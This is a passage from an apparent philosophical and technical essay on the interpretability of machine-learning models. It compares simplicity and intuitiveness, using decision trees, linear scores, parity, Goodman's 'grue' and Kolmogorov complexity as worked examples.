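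The loan tree has no redundant conditions, but for some tasks no tree can avoid them. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs. A tree that gets every case right has to test the signs one at a time. An applicant with only the last sign gets a path with ten conditions, although that sign alone is enough for refusal. Reordering the signs only changes which applicant gets the long path. Souza and colleagues' explanation size is still ten for this path, because it merges only repeated tests of the same attribute and the ten signs are different attributes.

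Izza and colleagues looked for redundancy in decision trees trained on 67 public datasets. They used Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce interpretable trees, and limited its trees to a depth of 6. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees had at least one redundant condition. The average was 46.9% for a second program, ITI, whose trees are deeper and often test the same input several times on one path. In a tree for thyroid data, one path had a length of 40, although five or six inputs were enough.

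Optimal sparse trees also have redundant paths, which test more conditions than the prediction needs. In published examples from two programs that search for such trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, trained on tic-tac-toe boards, has a path with five conditions, but two of them, that X holds the top right and bottom right corners, are enough to determine the prediction. In a published tree for predicting reoffending, one path tests prior offences, age and juvenile crimes, but the prediction is the same whatever the juvenile record.

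A program can remove the redundancy in milliseconds. It drops one condition at a time, checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different answer, and restores the condition if so. Every condition left in the resulting reason is necessary to it, but a smaller reason may exist. For example, suppose the tree predicts that the user will skip a long follow-up by an unknown author. The length alone is a sufficient reason. Being a follow-up and having an unknown author are also sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone. If the program drops the length first, it ends up with those two conditions instead of the length alone. Finding the smallest reason every time is the NP-complete problem in the table.

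Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations, but that definition is debatable. The conditions on a path are always enough to determine the tree's output, so a reader who relies on them will never predict the wrong output for a case that meets them. The reader can still go wrong by assuming that every condition on the path was needed.

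### One decision or all decisions

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare questions about one decision with questions about the whole model. They call a set of inputs globally sufficient if its values determine the decision in every possible case. Inputs outside the smallest such set never affect a decision. A lender would want to show that gender is one of these inputs.

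For a tree, finding the smallest globally sufficient set of inputs takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision is NP-complete. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, meaning ones from which no input can be removed, and any of them could be the smallest. A whole model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, because the inputs shared by any two globally sufficient sets are also globally sufficient. A program can therefore find it by starting with all the inputs and dropping unnecessary ones in any order. The global question is also easier than the local one for multilayer networks, though it remains coNP-complete.

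For linear classifiers it is the other way round: the question about one decision takes polynomial time and the global one is coNP-complete. Suppose a score approves an applicant when

$$4a+4b+c\geq 4$$

where each input is 0 or 1. The input $c$ has a non-zero weight but never affects a decision. The other two inputs contribute 0, 4 or 8, and one more point never carries a total across the cutoff. With a hundred different weights, it is much harder to tell whether some combination of the others falls just short of the cutoff. This is closely related to the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. So although a linear model applies one formula to everybody, the formula may not reveal which inputs can matter.

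Counting completions is equally hard at both levels for all three kinds of model.

### Ensembles

An ensemble, such as a random forest of decision trees, combines the votes of several models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that ensembles of trees or linear models can be hard to question even when each member is easy to question. Checking a proposed sufficient reason takes polynomial time for one tree or one linear model, but it is coNP-complete for an ensemble of either. Finding the smallest change also takes polynomial time for a single model and is NP-complete for an ensemble.

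The questions stay hard even if every member has a fixed size, as long as the number of members can grow. With only a few trees, several of the questions take polynomial time again, but two linear models are enough to make the questions hard. Suppose one score passes applicants with at least 100 points, another passes those with at most 100 of the same points, and the lender requires both. Only applicants with exactly 100 points get a loan, so finding out whether anyone could get one is the subset-sum problem.

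Counting the parts of models doesn't show how hard it is to answer questions about them. Two linear models with the same 200 binary inputs have 402 parameters in total, and three trees with 134 questions each have 402 questions. The three trees have about 2.5 million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one. The linear models have $2^{200}$ combinations of inputs. An algorithm might not need to try them all, but no known method is fast in every case.

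### Worst cases and small trees

These hardness results concern the worst case as models grow, so one can object that they have little bearing on a tree with ten questions. Such a tree uses at most ten inputs, so at most 1,024 sets of inputs could be the smallest sufficient reason, and a laptop can check them all almost instantly. Barceló and colleagues accept that their analysis needs refining, and would like one that relies less on the worst case and identifies what makes a class of models hard to interpret in practice. They also don't claim to have the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people's subjective understanding.

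The objection holds when a computer examines a small tree. It is less convincing when a person has to find the answer, because 1,024 sets are a lot to check by hand. A reader can also easily miss the redundant condition in the discussion-post tree, even though that tree has only three questions. People often call much larger models "simple" too, such as linear models with hundreds of inputs. At that size, whether a question can be answered exactly in practice can depend on the form of the model. A developer who expects to be asked whether some attribute ever affects a decision therefore has a reason to choose a tree over a linear model, even if the tree has more parts.

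## Intuitiveness of inputs, parameters and calculations

If the lender relabelled the loan tree's inputs V1, V2 and V3, every proof about the tree would still hold, but a loan officer could no longer make sense of it. Long before Lipton, Michalski (1983) proposed a comprehensibility postulate in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* that the relabelled tree would fail. Under this postulate, what a computer learns from examples should resemble, in both meaning and structure, the description a human expert might give of the same things. A person should be able to understand each component as a single chunk of information and put it directly into words.

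Lipton's condition of decomposability is similar, but it applies to each input, parameter and calculation separately. A model can meet it without meeting Michalski's. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives a rule that a program learned from data on road deaths: if a country dates from 2006 and its people speak Serbo-Croatian, its risk of traffic accidents is low. Both parts of the rule are easy to understand, but an expert on road safety would be unlikely to combine them, because together they do little more than identify Serbia and Montenegro.

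Michalski thought the postulate crucial. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, later researchers rarely did anything about it except prefer simple models.

### Three senses of "intuitive"

Lipton gives examples of intuitive explanations but doesn't define "intuitive", which covers at least three properties. A part of a model is meaningful if it represents something the reader has a concept of. It is expected if it agrees with what the reader already knows or believes. It is graspable if the reader can predict how changing it would change the output. The table applies these properties to some parts that a loan officer might come across.

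| Part of a model | Meaningful | Expected | Graspable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Debt ratio above 40%" in the loan tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "V7 above 0.4" in the same place | No | The officer can't tell | Yes |
| A weight of +0.5 on late payments in the loan score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Income as an input to a large neural network | Yes | Yes, though its effect is unknown | No |

A part of a model can have a familiar label without being meaningful. Fuzzy systems, for example, use rules such as "if income is low and debt is high, the risk is high", where an income can be low to some degree. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, regard natural language as a key factor in making such rules readable. But training can change which values a term covers. If "low income" comes to include $90,000, the rule is still easy to read but misleads anyone who takes the words in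 their ordinary sense. Researchers in this field call the match between what a label means to a reader and what it stands for in the model "cointension".

### Syntactic, epistemic and pragmatic interpretability

Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability differently. A model has syntactic interpretability if a user can understand what it encodes, epistemic interpretability if it fits existing knowledge of the domain, and pragmatic interpretability if it serves the user's purpose. In one of their examples, a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Its syntactic interpretability is high because it is easy to apply, but its epistemic interpretability is low because it doesn't fit what people know about the weather. A model that predicts roughly the same temperature tomorrow as today is just as easy to apply and agrees with experience,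 but it has little pragmatic value to someone who wants an explanation of the forecast.

Expected parts give a model epistemic interpretability, and graspable parts contribute to syntactic interpretability, but the match is only approximate. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. A patient clerk with a calculator could apply a small neural network without a mistake and still not know how a higher income would change its output. The clerk could also apply the tree with V7 in it, so comprehensibility in this sense doesn't require meaningful inputs. Fürnkranz and colleagues consider asking people to give a learned concept a suitable name partly a test of epistemic interpretability.

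None of the three senses of "intuitive" corresponds to pragmatic interpretability, because pragmatic interpretability depends on what the reader wants from the model as a whole. For example, when a patient catches a disease, the doctor may want an explanation in terms of the patient's medical conditions, while the patient may want one in terms of their own habits.

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that a model which conflicts with a user's prior knowledge will have little pragmatic value. That seems too strong. Lipton mentions researchers who study models to find hypotheses they can test by experiment, and they may be most interested in the parts of a model that nobody expected.

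How well a model matches a user's expectations can be measured partly by counting the constraints it violates. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a model as more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes. A common constraint is monotonicity, which requires that increasing an input move the output in only one direction. For example, a lender might require that an extra late payment never help an applicant. The loan score satisfies this constraint because its weight on late payments is negative, but a larger tree might refuse people with three late payments and approve similar people with four. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study in which experts found rules that respected such constraints more acceptable.

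Someone still has to choose the constraints, and a short list is easy to satisfy. A model that approves every applicant satisfies all monotonicity constraints, because a late payment never improves an applicant's chances. Fürnkranz and colleagues say that a model which gives everyone the same answer is hardly justifiable, but their definition supports this only if the user adds another constraint, such as requiring late payments to affect the decision.

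Readers can also prefer one rule to another when both fit what they know. In an earlier study, users rated rules that a program had learned about the quality of life in cities. They gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of life if many events take place there, and low ratings to one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Large, rich cities have more of all these things, so neither rule contradicts prior knowledge. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the difference plausibility, meaning how likely a user is to accept a model. They have tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. Plausibility can also come from a stereotype. For example, users gave a high rating to the rule that an African capital has a low quality of life.

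### What makes a model graspable

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) examines how people grasp four kinds of model. The paper considers only the function that turns a model's inputs into outputs, not whether the model is true to the world. A person grasps this function to the extent that they can work out what would happen if an input changed, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating, perhaps from a graph. This skill must be teachable and testable, and a feeling of understanding is not enough.

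A linear model is easy to understand because its behaviour can be read directly from its weights. The contributions of the inputs add up, so a reader can consider each input separately. A given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who has seen how the model responds at one point knows how it responds at every other. In the loan example, another late payment lowers the score by 0.5 points for every applicant.

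A tree doesn't allow this inference, because the effect of one input can depend on another. In the loan tree, a third late payment leads to refusal for an applicant with a debt ratio of 35% but makes no difference at 45%. The reader has to look at the whole tree to see how it divides applicants into groups, and then find the answer for each group. Räz describes these as two paradigms of interpretability, in which people understand a linear model through its formula and a tree through the way it divides up the cases.

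Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, combine features of both. The training program adds up terms that are zero on one side of a threshold and change in a straight line on the other. We write $(z)_+$ for the value of $z$ if it is positive and for 0 otherwise. A lender's MARS model might include these invented terms:

$$-0.05\,(60-\text{income})_+ \;-\; 0.02\,(\text{late payments}-1)_+\,(\text{debt ratio}-40)_+$$

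The income term subtracts 0.05 points for every thousand dollars of income below $60,000, and income above that level doesn't change the score. The other term is zero unless the applicant has both more than one late payment and a debt ratio above 40%. An applicant with three late payments and a debt ratio of 50% loses 0.02 × 2 × 10 = 0.4 points.

A full model may have dozens of these terms, but a reader can group them by the number of inputs they contain:

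$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

This form shows which inputs act alone and which interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The reader can plot each part that has only one or two inputs. The training program prunes the model using a criterion that penalizes both extra inputs and extra thresholds. Räz treats having few inputs and having few thresholds as two kinds of simplicity, and notes that no theory determines the right balance between them.

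Basic generalized additive models contain only a constant and functions of a single input. The effect of changing one input never depends on the others, so a person can read the model one graph at a time. But each function can have almost any smooth shape, so some curves may be easy to look at but hard to describe. MARS uses simpler curves but allows interactions between inputs.

Räz concludes that interpretability varies along four dimensions. It falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the response to a single input becomes less linear, and as interactions involve more inputs or take more complicated forms. These can't simply be added up into one score. A model in which more than two inputs interact can still be interpretable, even though nobody can plot the result. Even a small tree can contain such interactions, and people can follow them because each step is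 a yes-or-no question.

Lipton says that interpretability is either universally agreed upon or ill-defined, and favours the latter. Räz thinks it is varied but not ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods, but it is usually clear whether a given proof works.

Graspability is the sense of "intuitive" closest to simplicity. Researchers already use counts like the number of inputs and the size of the model, and one can also count how many inputs interact. However, none of Räz's four dimensions depends on what the inputs mean, so relabelling the loan tree's inputs V1, V2 and V3 doesn't change its score on any of them.

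### The weights of a linear model

Lipton suggests that someone could explain the weights of a linear model as strengths of association between each input and the outcome. But he warns that weights are fragile. In his example, flu vaccination might seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes inputs such as old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The following invented figures show how including age can reverse the apparent effect.

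| | Old | Young | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 160 of 800 ill (20%) | 10 of 200 ill (5%) | 170 of 1,000 ill (17%) |
| Unvaccinated | 60 of 200 ill (30%) | 64 of 800 ill (8%) | 124 of 1,000 ill (12.4%) |

Vaccinated people are less likely to fall ill in both age groups but more likely to fall ill overall, since most of them are old. If an analyst trains a linear model by least squares with vaccination as its only input, the result is

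risk = 0.124 + 0.046 × vaccinated

where "vaccinated" is 1 or 0. If the analyst adds an input for old age, the result is

risk = 0.087 − 0.065 × vaccinated + 0.185 × old

The two weights on vaccination differ because the smaller model leaves out age, so its weight on vaccination includes part of the effect of age. Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6, and being old adds 0.185 to the risk. The weight on vaccination without age is therefore −0.065 + 0.6 × 0.185 = +0.046.

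Both weights are meaningful and graspable, because the reader knows what vaccination is and can see how the output changes when the input goes from 0 to 1. Most readers would expect the weight to be negative. But a positive weight is correct for an insurer that knows who is vaccinated but not how old they are, since it should expect more illness among the vaccinated. The same weight would badly mislead somebody deciding whether to have the vaccine.

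The weight with the expected sign puts the reduction in risk at 6.5 percentage points for everyone, but the table shows a reduction of 10 points for the old and 3 for the young. The weight is the average of the two because the age groups are equally large and their vaccination rates mirror each other. A tree with three questions, one about age and one about vaccination in each age group, would give all four rates exactly. The weight might change again if the analyst added immune deficiency as an input. A reader who stops checking once the sign looks right could miss these problems. An unexpected sign can be more useful if it prompts someone to look for a missing input, as with a well-known pneumonia model.

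Räz accepts that the dependence on other inputs is a real problem, but he places it outside his analysis because it concerns understanding the world with the model, not understanding the model itself. Both flu equations are easy to understand in the latter sense. This is a good defence of the claim that linear weights are graspable, but it does not support the claim that a weight shows how strongly vaccination and illness are associated, because that is a claim about the world.

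Even graspability can fail if the inputs are connected. The applicant with an income of $48,000 and a debt ratio of 35% pays $1,400 a month towards her debts. From the weight on income, she would expect a raise of $8,000 to add 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 points to her score. But if her payments stay the same, the raise also reduces her debt ratio to 30%, which adds another 0.5. Her score rises by 0.9 points, more than twice what she expected. The weight correctly gives the effect of a higher income at a fixed debt ratio, but her ratio would stay fixed only if she paid more towards her debts.

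### Engineered and anonymous inputs

The debt ratio is an engineered input, meaning that it is calculated from other data. Lipton's condition rules out some engineered inputs, but this one makes the loan tree easier to read. If the tree had only monthly payments and monthly income, it could not compare them directly. It would need a series of questions, such as whether payments exceed $1,200 when income is below $3,000, and then whether they exceed $1,600 when income is below $4,000. The single question about the ratio replaces all of these, and it is meaningful because lenders are already familiar with debt ratios.

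Credit scores also use mildly engineered inputs. Lipton reports that FICO's inputs include yes-or-no variables that show which range a debt ratio or the average age of an applicant's accounts falls into. A reader can still say in a few words what each of these variables means, but can't do the same for V7. Publishing the formula for V7 would show how it is calculated but wouldn't give the reader a concept for the result.

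A developer could call V7 "financial stability", but readers would need evidence that the name fits. Names affect how well people follow a model. In the experiments in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), people's understanding of small logic programs depended on both the programs' complexity and whether they contained anonymous symbols. A misleading name could be worse than none, since a reader who sees "V7" at least knows that they have to find out what it means. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that many learning methods form hidden variables during training, and that people must understand what these variables mean for decisions to be transparent. In neural networks, researchers have to find such variables before they can name them.

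Rescaling an input changes its weight. If a loan score gives income a weight of 0.05 when it is measured in thousands of dollars, the weight becomes 0.00005 when income is measured in dollars. The predictions are identical, but a reader who overlooks the units might conclude from the second weight that income hardly matters. An input is therefore interpretable only if the reader knows what it measures and in what units. To predict the effect of changing an input, the reader must also know which other inputs would change with it.

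### Intuitive to whom

A doctor can read "diastolic blood pressure over 150" and know at once that the patient is in danger, but many patients would not recognise the measurement. Some formal definitions account for this by specifying the readers. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives one in which the comprehensibility $C(S,P)$ of a program $P$ to a population $S$ is the average accuracy with which people from $S$ classify new cases after studying $P$ briefly and then putting it away. A companion measure, $T(S,P)$, is the average time they spend studying it. Comprehensibility on this definition depends on the readers as well as the program, so the same decision tree for loans would have different scores for credit analysts and applicants.

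A developer might try to serve both groups by giving laypeople a simplified account. Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that this account may mislead laypeople if nobody tells them how it differs from the full one, but describing every difference may overwhelm them with the information it was meant to leave out. An expert could guide each reader through the differences that matter for their purposes, but this would cost much more.

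If every reader could decide what counts as intuitive, the property would be useless to an auditor. Räz notes that in science a community, rather than any one reader, decides whether people can grasp an explanation. Agreement between readers could be a similar standard for the parts of a model. The auditor would choose a group, ask several members to judge each part separately, and publish the results so that others could repeat the test.

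Suppose two credit analysts each judge whether the 20 parts of a model make sense. Both accept 12 parts and both reject four. Each also accepts two that the other rejects. They agree on 16 parts, or 80%, but some agreement would occur by chance. Since each analyst accepts 70% of the parts, the chance level is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

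$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.52$$

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The analysts' kappa is about halfway between, so they partly agree on what "makes sense", but they differ enough that the auditor shouldn't rely on a single analyst.

Kappa measures only agreement, so two analysts who rejected the same 15 parts and accepted the other five would score a perfect 1 for a mostly unintuitive model. The auditor would also have to report how many parts they accepted. Two analysts may agree that the debt ratio makes sense even though one thinks it includes rent and the other thinks it doesn't. The result also depends on who is asked, because credit analysts may agree about parts that hardly any applicant understands.

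Readers can also share a mistake. Räz admits that a scientific community can be wrong about what it grasps. A panel of doctors might unanimously reject the positive weight on flu vaccination, even though the weight correctly summarises the data. Users also readily agreed about African capitals.

Some of these problems disappear if the auditor asks for answers that someone can check. To test whether a part is meaningful, the auditor can ask readers to write down what they think it measures, then compare their answers with the records of how the developer computed it. To test whether it is graspable, the auditor can ask them to predict how the output will change when the input does, then run the model. Expectations are harder to check. The auditor can't tell from the model's output whether readers were right to expect a negative weight on vaccination, and needs evidence about the vaccine.

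## Where simplicity and intuitiveness separate

A model can be simple, intuitive, both, or neither. Models with only one of these properties are useful for testing the two definitions of transparency. They also raise doubt about whether anyone can count a model's parts without first judging which parts make sense.

### The four combinations

The loan tree is both small and intuitive, with only three questions that all make sense to a loan officer.

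Parity is small but unintuitive. It takes ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are yes:

$$f(x)=(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}) \bmod 2$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. Suppose a lender records ten facts about each applicant, such as whether she owns a home and whether she missed a payment last year, and approves anyone for whom an odd number are true. A clerk can apply the rule in seconds. But if three of the facts are true of an applicant, the lender would reject her if she bought a home, then approve her if she also missed a payment.

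No single input affects the average decision. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, the lender approves exactly half of the 512 that describe homeowners and exactly half of the 512 that don't. A linear model fitted to all the combinations by least squares gives every input a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 each time. Someone who knows nine of the ten facts can't tell what the decision will be.

Parity is intuitive in some ways. The lender's ten facts are all meaningful, and a reader can predict that changing any one of them will reverse the decision. But the reader can't say whether owning a home helps, and nobody would expect a lending rule to work this way. An engineer might find the same formula natural in another setting, since computers use parity to detect errors in transmitted data.

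A points table can be large even though each line is intuitive. A table for scoring loan applicants might have 400 lines, such as "card payment late in March: −4" and "salary paid into this account: +6". A loan officer could read any line, see that the points go in a sensible direction, and say how it would change an applicant's score. But scoring one applicant by hand would take perhaps 20 minutes, and few people could tell from reading the table which kinds of applicant would be refused.

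A neural network with 200 anonymous inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output is both large and unintuitive. It has 30,301 parameters, and each prediction takes 30,100 multiplications. A person who needed ten seconds per multiplication would take about 84 hours to work through one prediction. Doing so would not reveal what an input such as V7 measures.

### The size of parity in different kinds of model

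The parity of ten yes-or-no inputs has a short formula, but its decision tree is as large as a tree with ten such inputs ever needs to be. Changing any input reverses the output, so every path must test all ten. The tree therefore has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions.

| Way of writing parity | Size with 10 inputs | Size with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1,023 questions | 1,048,575 questions |
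| Decision diagram, whose branches can rejoin | 19 questions | 39 questions |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 20 hidden units |
| Formula | One line | One line |

The diagram is much smaller than the tree because it only tracks whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even. It needs one question about the first input and two about each later input, one for an odd count and one for an even count.

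In the neural network, the first hidden unit switches on if at least one input is yes, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, and keeps alternating. If three inputs are yes, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are yes, it is 0. This network is an example of Lipton's suggestion that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. Most people could learn how the ten units work in a few minutes but would learn little from reading the tree's 1,023 questions.

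All four versions give the same output for every input, so their sizes measure how well each kind of model suits parity rather than how complicated parity is.

### Why counting depends on a choice of questions

The size of a model also depends on which inputs its questions may use. This leads to an argument that counting presupposes a judgement about what is intuitive:

1. The number of parts in a model depends on which basic questions its developer may use.
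2. Counting can't settle which basic questions to allow.
3. So a count measures transparency only if the reader already understands the basic questions.

The loan tree illustrates the first step. Suppose the developer adds an input called D, which is "yes" whenever the original tree would approve the applicant. The whole tree then shrinks to one question:

- Is D "yes"? Approve if it is, refuse if not.

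The new tree has two leaves instead of four and makes the same decisions, but is no easier to understand. The developer could do the same to the 30,301-parameter network. The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar joke in his lectures. He defined a quantity U, called "unworldliness", as the sum of the mismatches between the two sides of every physical law, and then wrote the whole of physics as U = 0.

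Lenders already use inputs that resemble D. A bank that approves everyone with a credit score above 680 has a model with one question, but another company calculates that score from many items in each applicant's credit history. Whether the bank's model is transparent to its staff depends mostly on what they know about the score.

D hides a calculation that could be counted as part of the model. If we count the calculations behind the inputs, the one-question tree is no smaller than the original. But then we must also count the division that produces the debt ratio, the additions that produce an applicant's monthly income, and any earlier calculations in the payroll software. We have to stop somewhere, and people usually stop at quantities they think the reader understands. Deciding which quantities those are requires the judgement that counting was supposed to avoid.

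### Goodman's "grue"

The second step of the argument draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a future date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second implies that any emeralds first observed from that date on are blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* says the puzzle shows that learning from experience requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from non-projectible ones.

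Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a person starts with. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university notes, goes through Goodman's argument for this. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a date and two colours. "Bleen" is the reverse of grue, meaning blue if someone first observes the object before 2040 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date and both of those words to define "green".

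The same symmetry appears if we write the definitions as decision trees. In our language, the tree for "grue" has three questions:

- Did anyone observe the object before 2040?
  - If yes: is it green? It is grue if so.
  - If no: is it blue? It is grue if so.

In the other language, "Is it grue?" is a single question, and "green" takes three:

- Did anyone observe the object before 2040?
  - If yes: is it grue? It is green if so.
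  - If no: is it bleen? It is green if so.

If we count questions, "green" is simpler in one language and "grue" is simpler in the other by the same margin, so we can't use the count to decide which language to start from.

Goodman kept trying to measure simplicity, and in *New notes on simplicity* he refined a method for computing the complexity of a theory's basic predicates. The method takes account of logical features such as reflexivity. (A relation is reflexive if everything bears it to itself, as with "is the same age as".) But a method based on logical form can't favour "green" over "grue", because the two have the same form. Goodman's answer to the puzzle was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions.

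Goodman asked which predictions the evidence supports, while a reader of a loan model may only want to know what the model does. But the two problems have the same structure. Which basic questions are sensible for an auditor also depends on the history and habits of a community, in this case the people who will read the model.

### Fixing the language by convention

One way to resist the argument is to agree on a fixed set of basic questions. Regulators could publish a list of permitted inputs, and developers could count leaves only in trees that use those inputs. Nobody could then add D, and two lenders' counts would be comparable.

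This would work well in practice, but it wouldn't refute the argument. If the regulators choose inputs that loan officers and applicants understand, the count measures transparency because the regulators judged well what is intuitive. If they choose another way, such as permitting every column in a credit bureau's database, the list may include a column like V7. In image recognition, the natural convention is to use raw pixels, which would permit the small digit-classifying tree that puzzled its author.

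A convention reduces how often anyone has to make the judgement. A panel could assess 50 inputs once, and developers could then compare thousands of models by counting. This seems the most reasonable way to use counts. A count needs a vocabulary that readers understand, but once readers have one, a model with four leaves gives them less to take in than one with 400.

### The invariance theorem

A more technical objection is that the choice of language hardly matters. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a version of description length that allows any computer program as a description. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program in language $U$ that outputs $x$. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

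$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$, which is a $U$ program that runs any $V$ program. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$. So the shortest $U$ program for $x$ is longer than the shortest $V$ program by at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on $x$. The same reasoning works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

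For very large objects, this is a good answer to the objection that description length is arbitrary. If the shortest description of a network takes billions of bits, a difference of a few thousand is negligible. But an interpreter for an ordinary programming language usually takes many thousands of bits, while the loan tree takes about 36 in the code described earlier. The constant can be far larger than the description of any model a person could read, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two languages will rank small models in the same order.

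It is easy to construct two codes that disagree about which tree is simpler. In the earlier code, a tree with eight leaves takes about 81 bits. A new code could write one particular eight-leaf tree as the single bit 0, and every other tree as a 1 followed by its old code. That eight-leaf tree now takes one bit and the loan tree takes 37. No description's length changes by more than 80 bits, so the two codes agree up to a constant, but they rank these two trees in opposite orders. The new code works the same way as adding D to the inputs.

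We can tell that the new code is contrived because it gives one tree special treatment for no reason, but the theorem doesn't exclude such codes.

The theorem also applies only to languages in which one can write an interpreter for any other, which rules out decision trees and linear models. For parity, no constant bounds the difference in size between the tree and the formula, because the tree roughly doubles in size with each new input. Most of the counts that developers report, such as leaves and non-zero weights, are specific to one of these restricted forms, so the theorem doesn't limit how much they depend on the choice of form.

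### Why understanding the parts may not be enough

A definition of transparency that relied only on intuitive parts would also fail, because a reader may understand each of several thousand parts and still not understand what they do together.

Suppose the points table with 400 lines takes off 50 points for a bankruptcy. Another 20 lines take off one point each and 20 more take off two, all for things more common among tenants than homeowners, such as a recent change of address or a short contract with an energy supplier. A tenant to whom all 40 lines apply loses 60 points, more than for a bankruptcy. A loan officer who approved each of the 400 lines separately would not have approved this combined penalty.

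The points table is an easy case because its points are only added together. If the effect of one line could depend on another, the officer would also have to consider 79,800 pairs of lines. Räz's four dimensions of interpretability include interactions for this reason.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel disputes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's suggestion that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that some programs would take longer than a human lifetime to check this way, and that even someone who finished might not know how the steps combine to produce the result or how much each contributed. Each unit of a neural network, for example, does something very simple, but a map of them all would explain little.

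Creel raises a related problem for Lipton's simulatability. Requiring a "reasonable time" improves on Humphreys, but a person who works through one prediction follows only one path through the model. In some programs the easiest path leads to an error message, and following it reveals almost nothing about the rest. Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to follow every path. Creel thinks this would still be incomplete, because a program can have infinitely many possible inputs, and that people instead need to know how the parts relate to each other.

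*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) discusses simulations of the universe built from Newton's law of gravity. Physicists understand the law that governs every step, but they often can't explain large-scale results, such as the shapes of galaxies, without further theories about collective behaviour.

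People understand some large things, such as cars and tax codes, by grouping the parts. The loan officer could sort the 400 lines under ten headings, such as housing and employment, and look at the subtotal for each. If the officer put the right lines under housing, that subtotal would show the effect on tenants. Like D, each subtotal is a new quantity calculated from existing inputs. The housing subtotal is more helpful than D because the officer has a concept for it, whereas D represents only the model's own answer. A large model can therefore be transparent if its parts and groups are both intuitive and there are few enough groups to consider together.

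### Structure first, or meaning first

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, two properties that resemble simplicity and intuitiveness. They call a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, or at least predict roughly how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. They call it explainable if people can connect that structure to what they know about the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would be equally interpretable if gravity were stronger or weaker, because its form would stay the same.

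Some models in physics are interpretable without being fully explainable. Cosmologists fit simple curves to simulations to describe how the density of a dark matter halo falls with distance from its centre. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but not why halos have this shape. If a program found that parity predicted loan repayments, parity would belong in the same category.

Gambhir and colleagues argue that the opposite case generally doesn't exist. Physicists have to identify part of a model before they can connect it to their knowledge, so some interpretability must come first. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a particle physics calculation whose integrals are almost impossible to do. Physicists can still see how the result depends on the strength of the force involved, and this partial grasp of the structure lets them relate it to theory. Gambhir and colleagues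 therefore treat the two properties as correlated, and compare them to axes that aren't at right angles.

The argument about D seems to reverse this order, since it requires a reader to understand the basic questions before a measure of structure means anything. Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability as independent of domain knowledge and compare it to description length, which would make it depend on a choice of language. But they also call it subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret, and say that giving meanings to parts helps people approximate a model. They give the example of the constant in Newton's law, which is easy to reason about once one thinks of it as the strength of gravity. So their measure of structure already includes some meaning.

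The two claims about order are compatible if they concern different tasks. A physicist has to find a component before explaining it, while someone who wants to say how large a model is first has to decide what counts as one component.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

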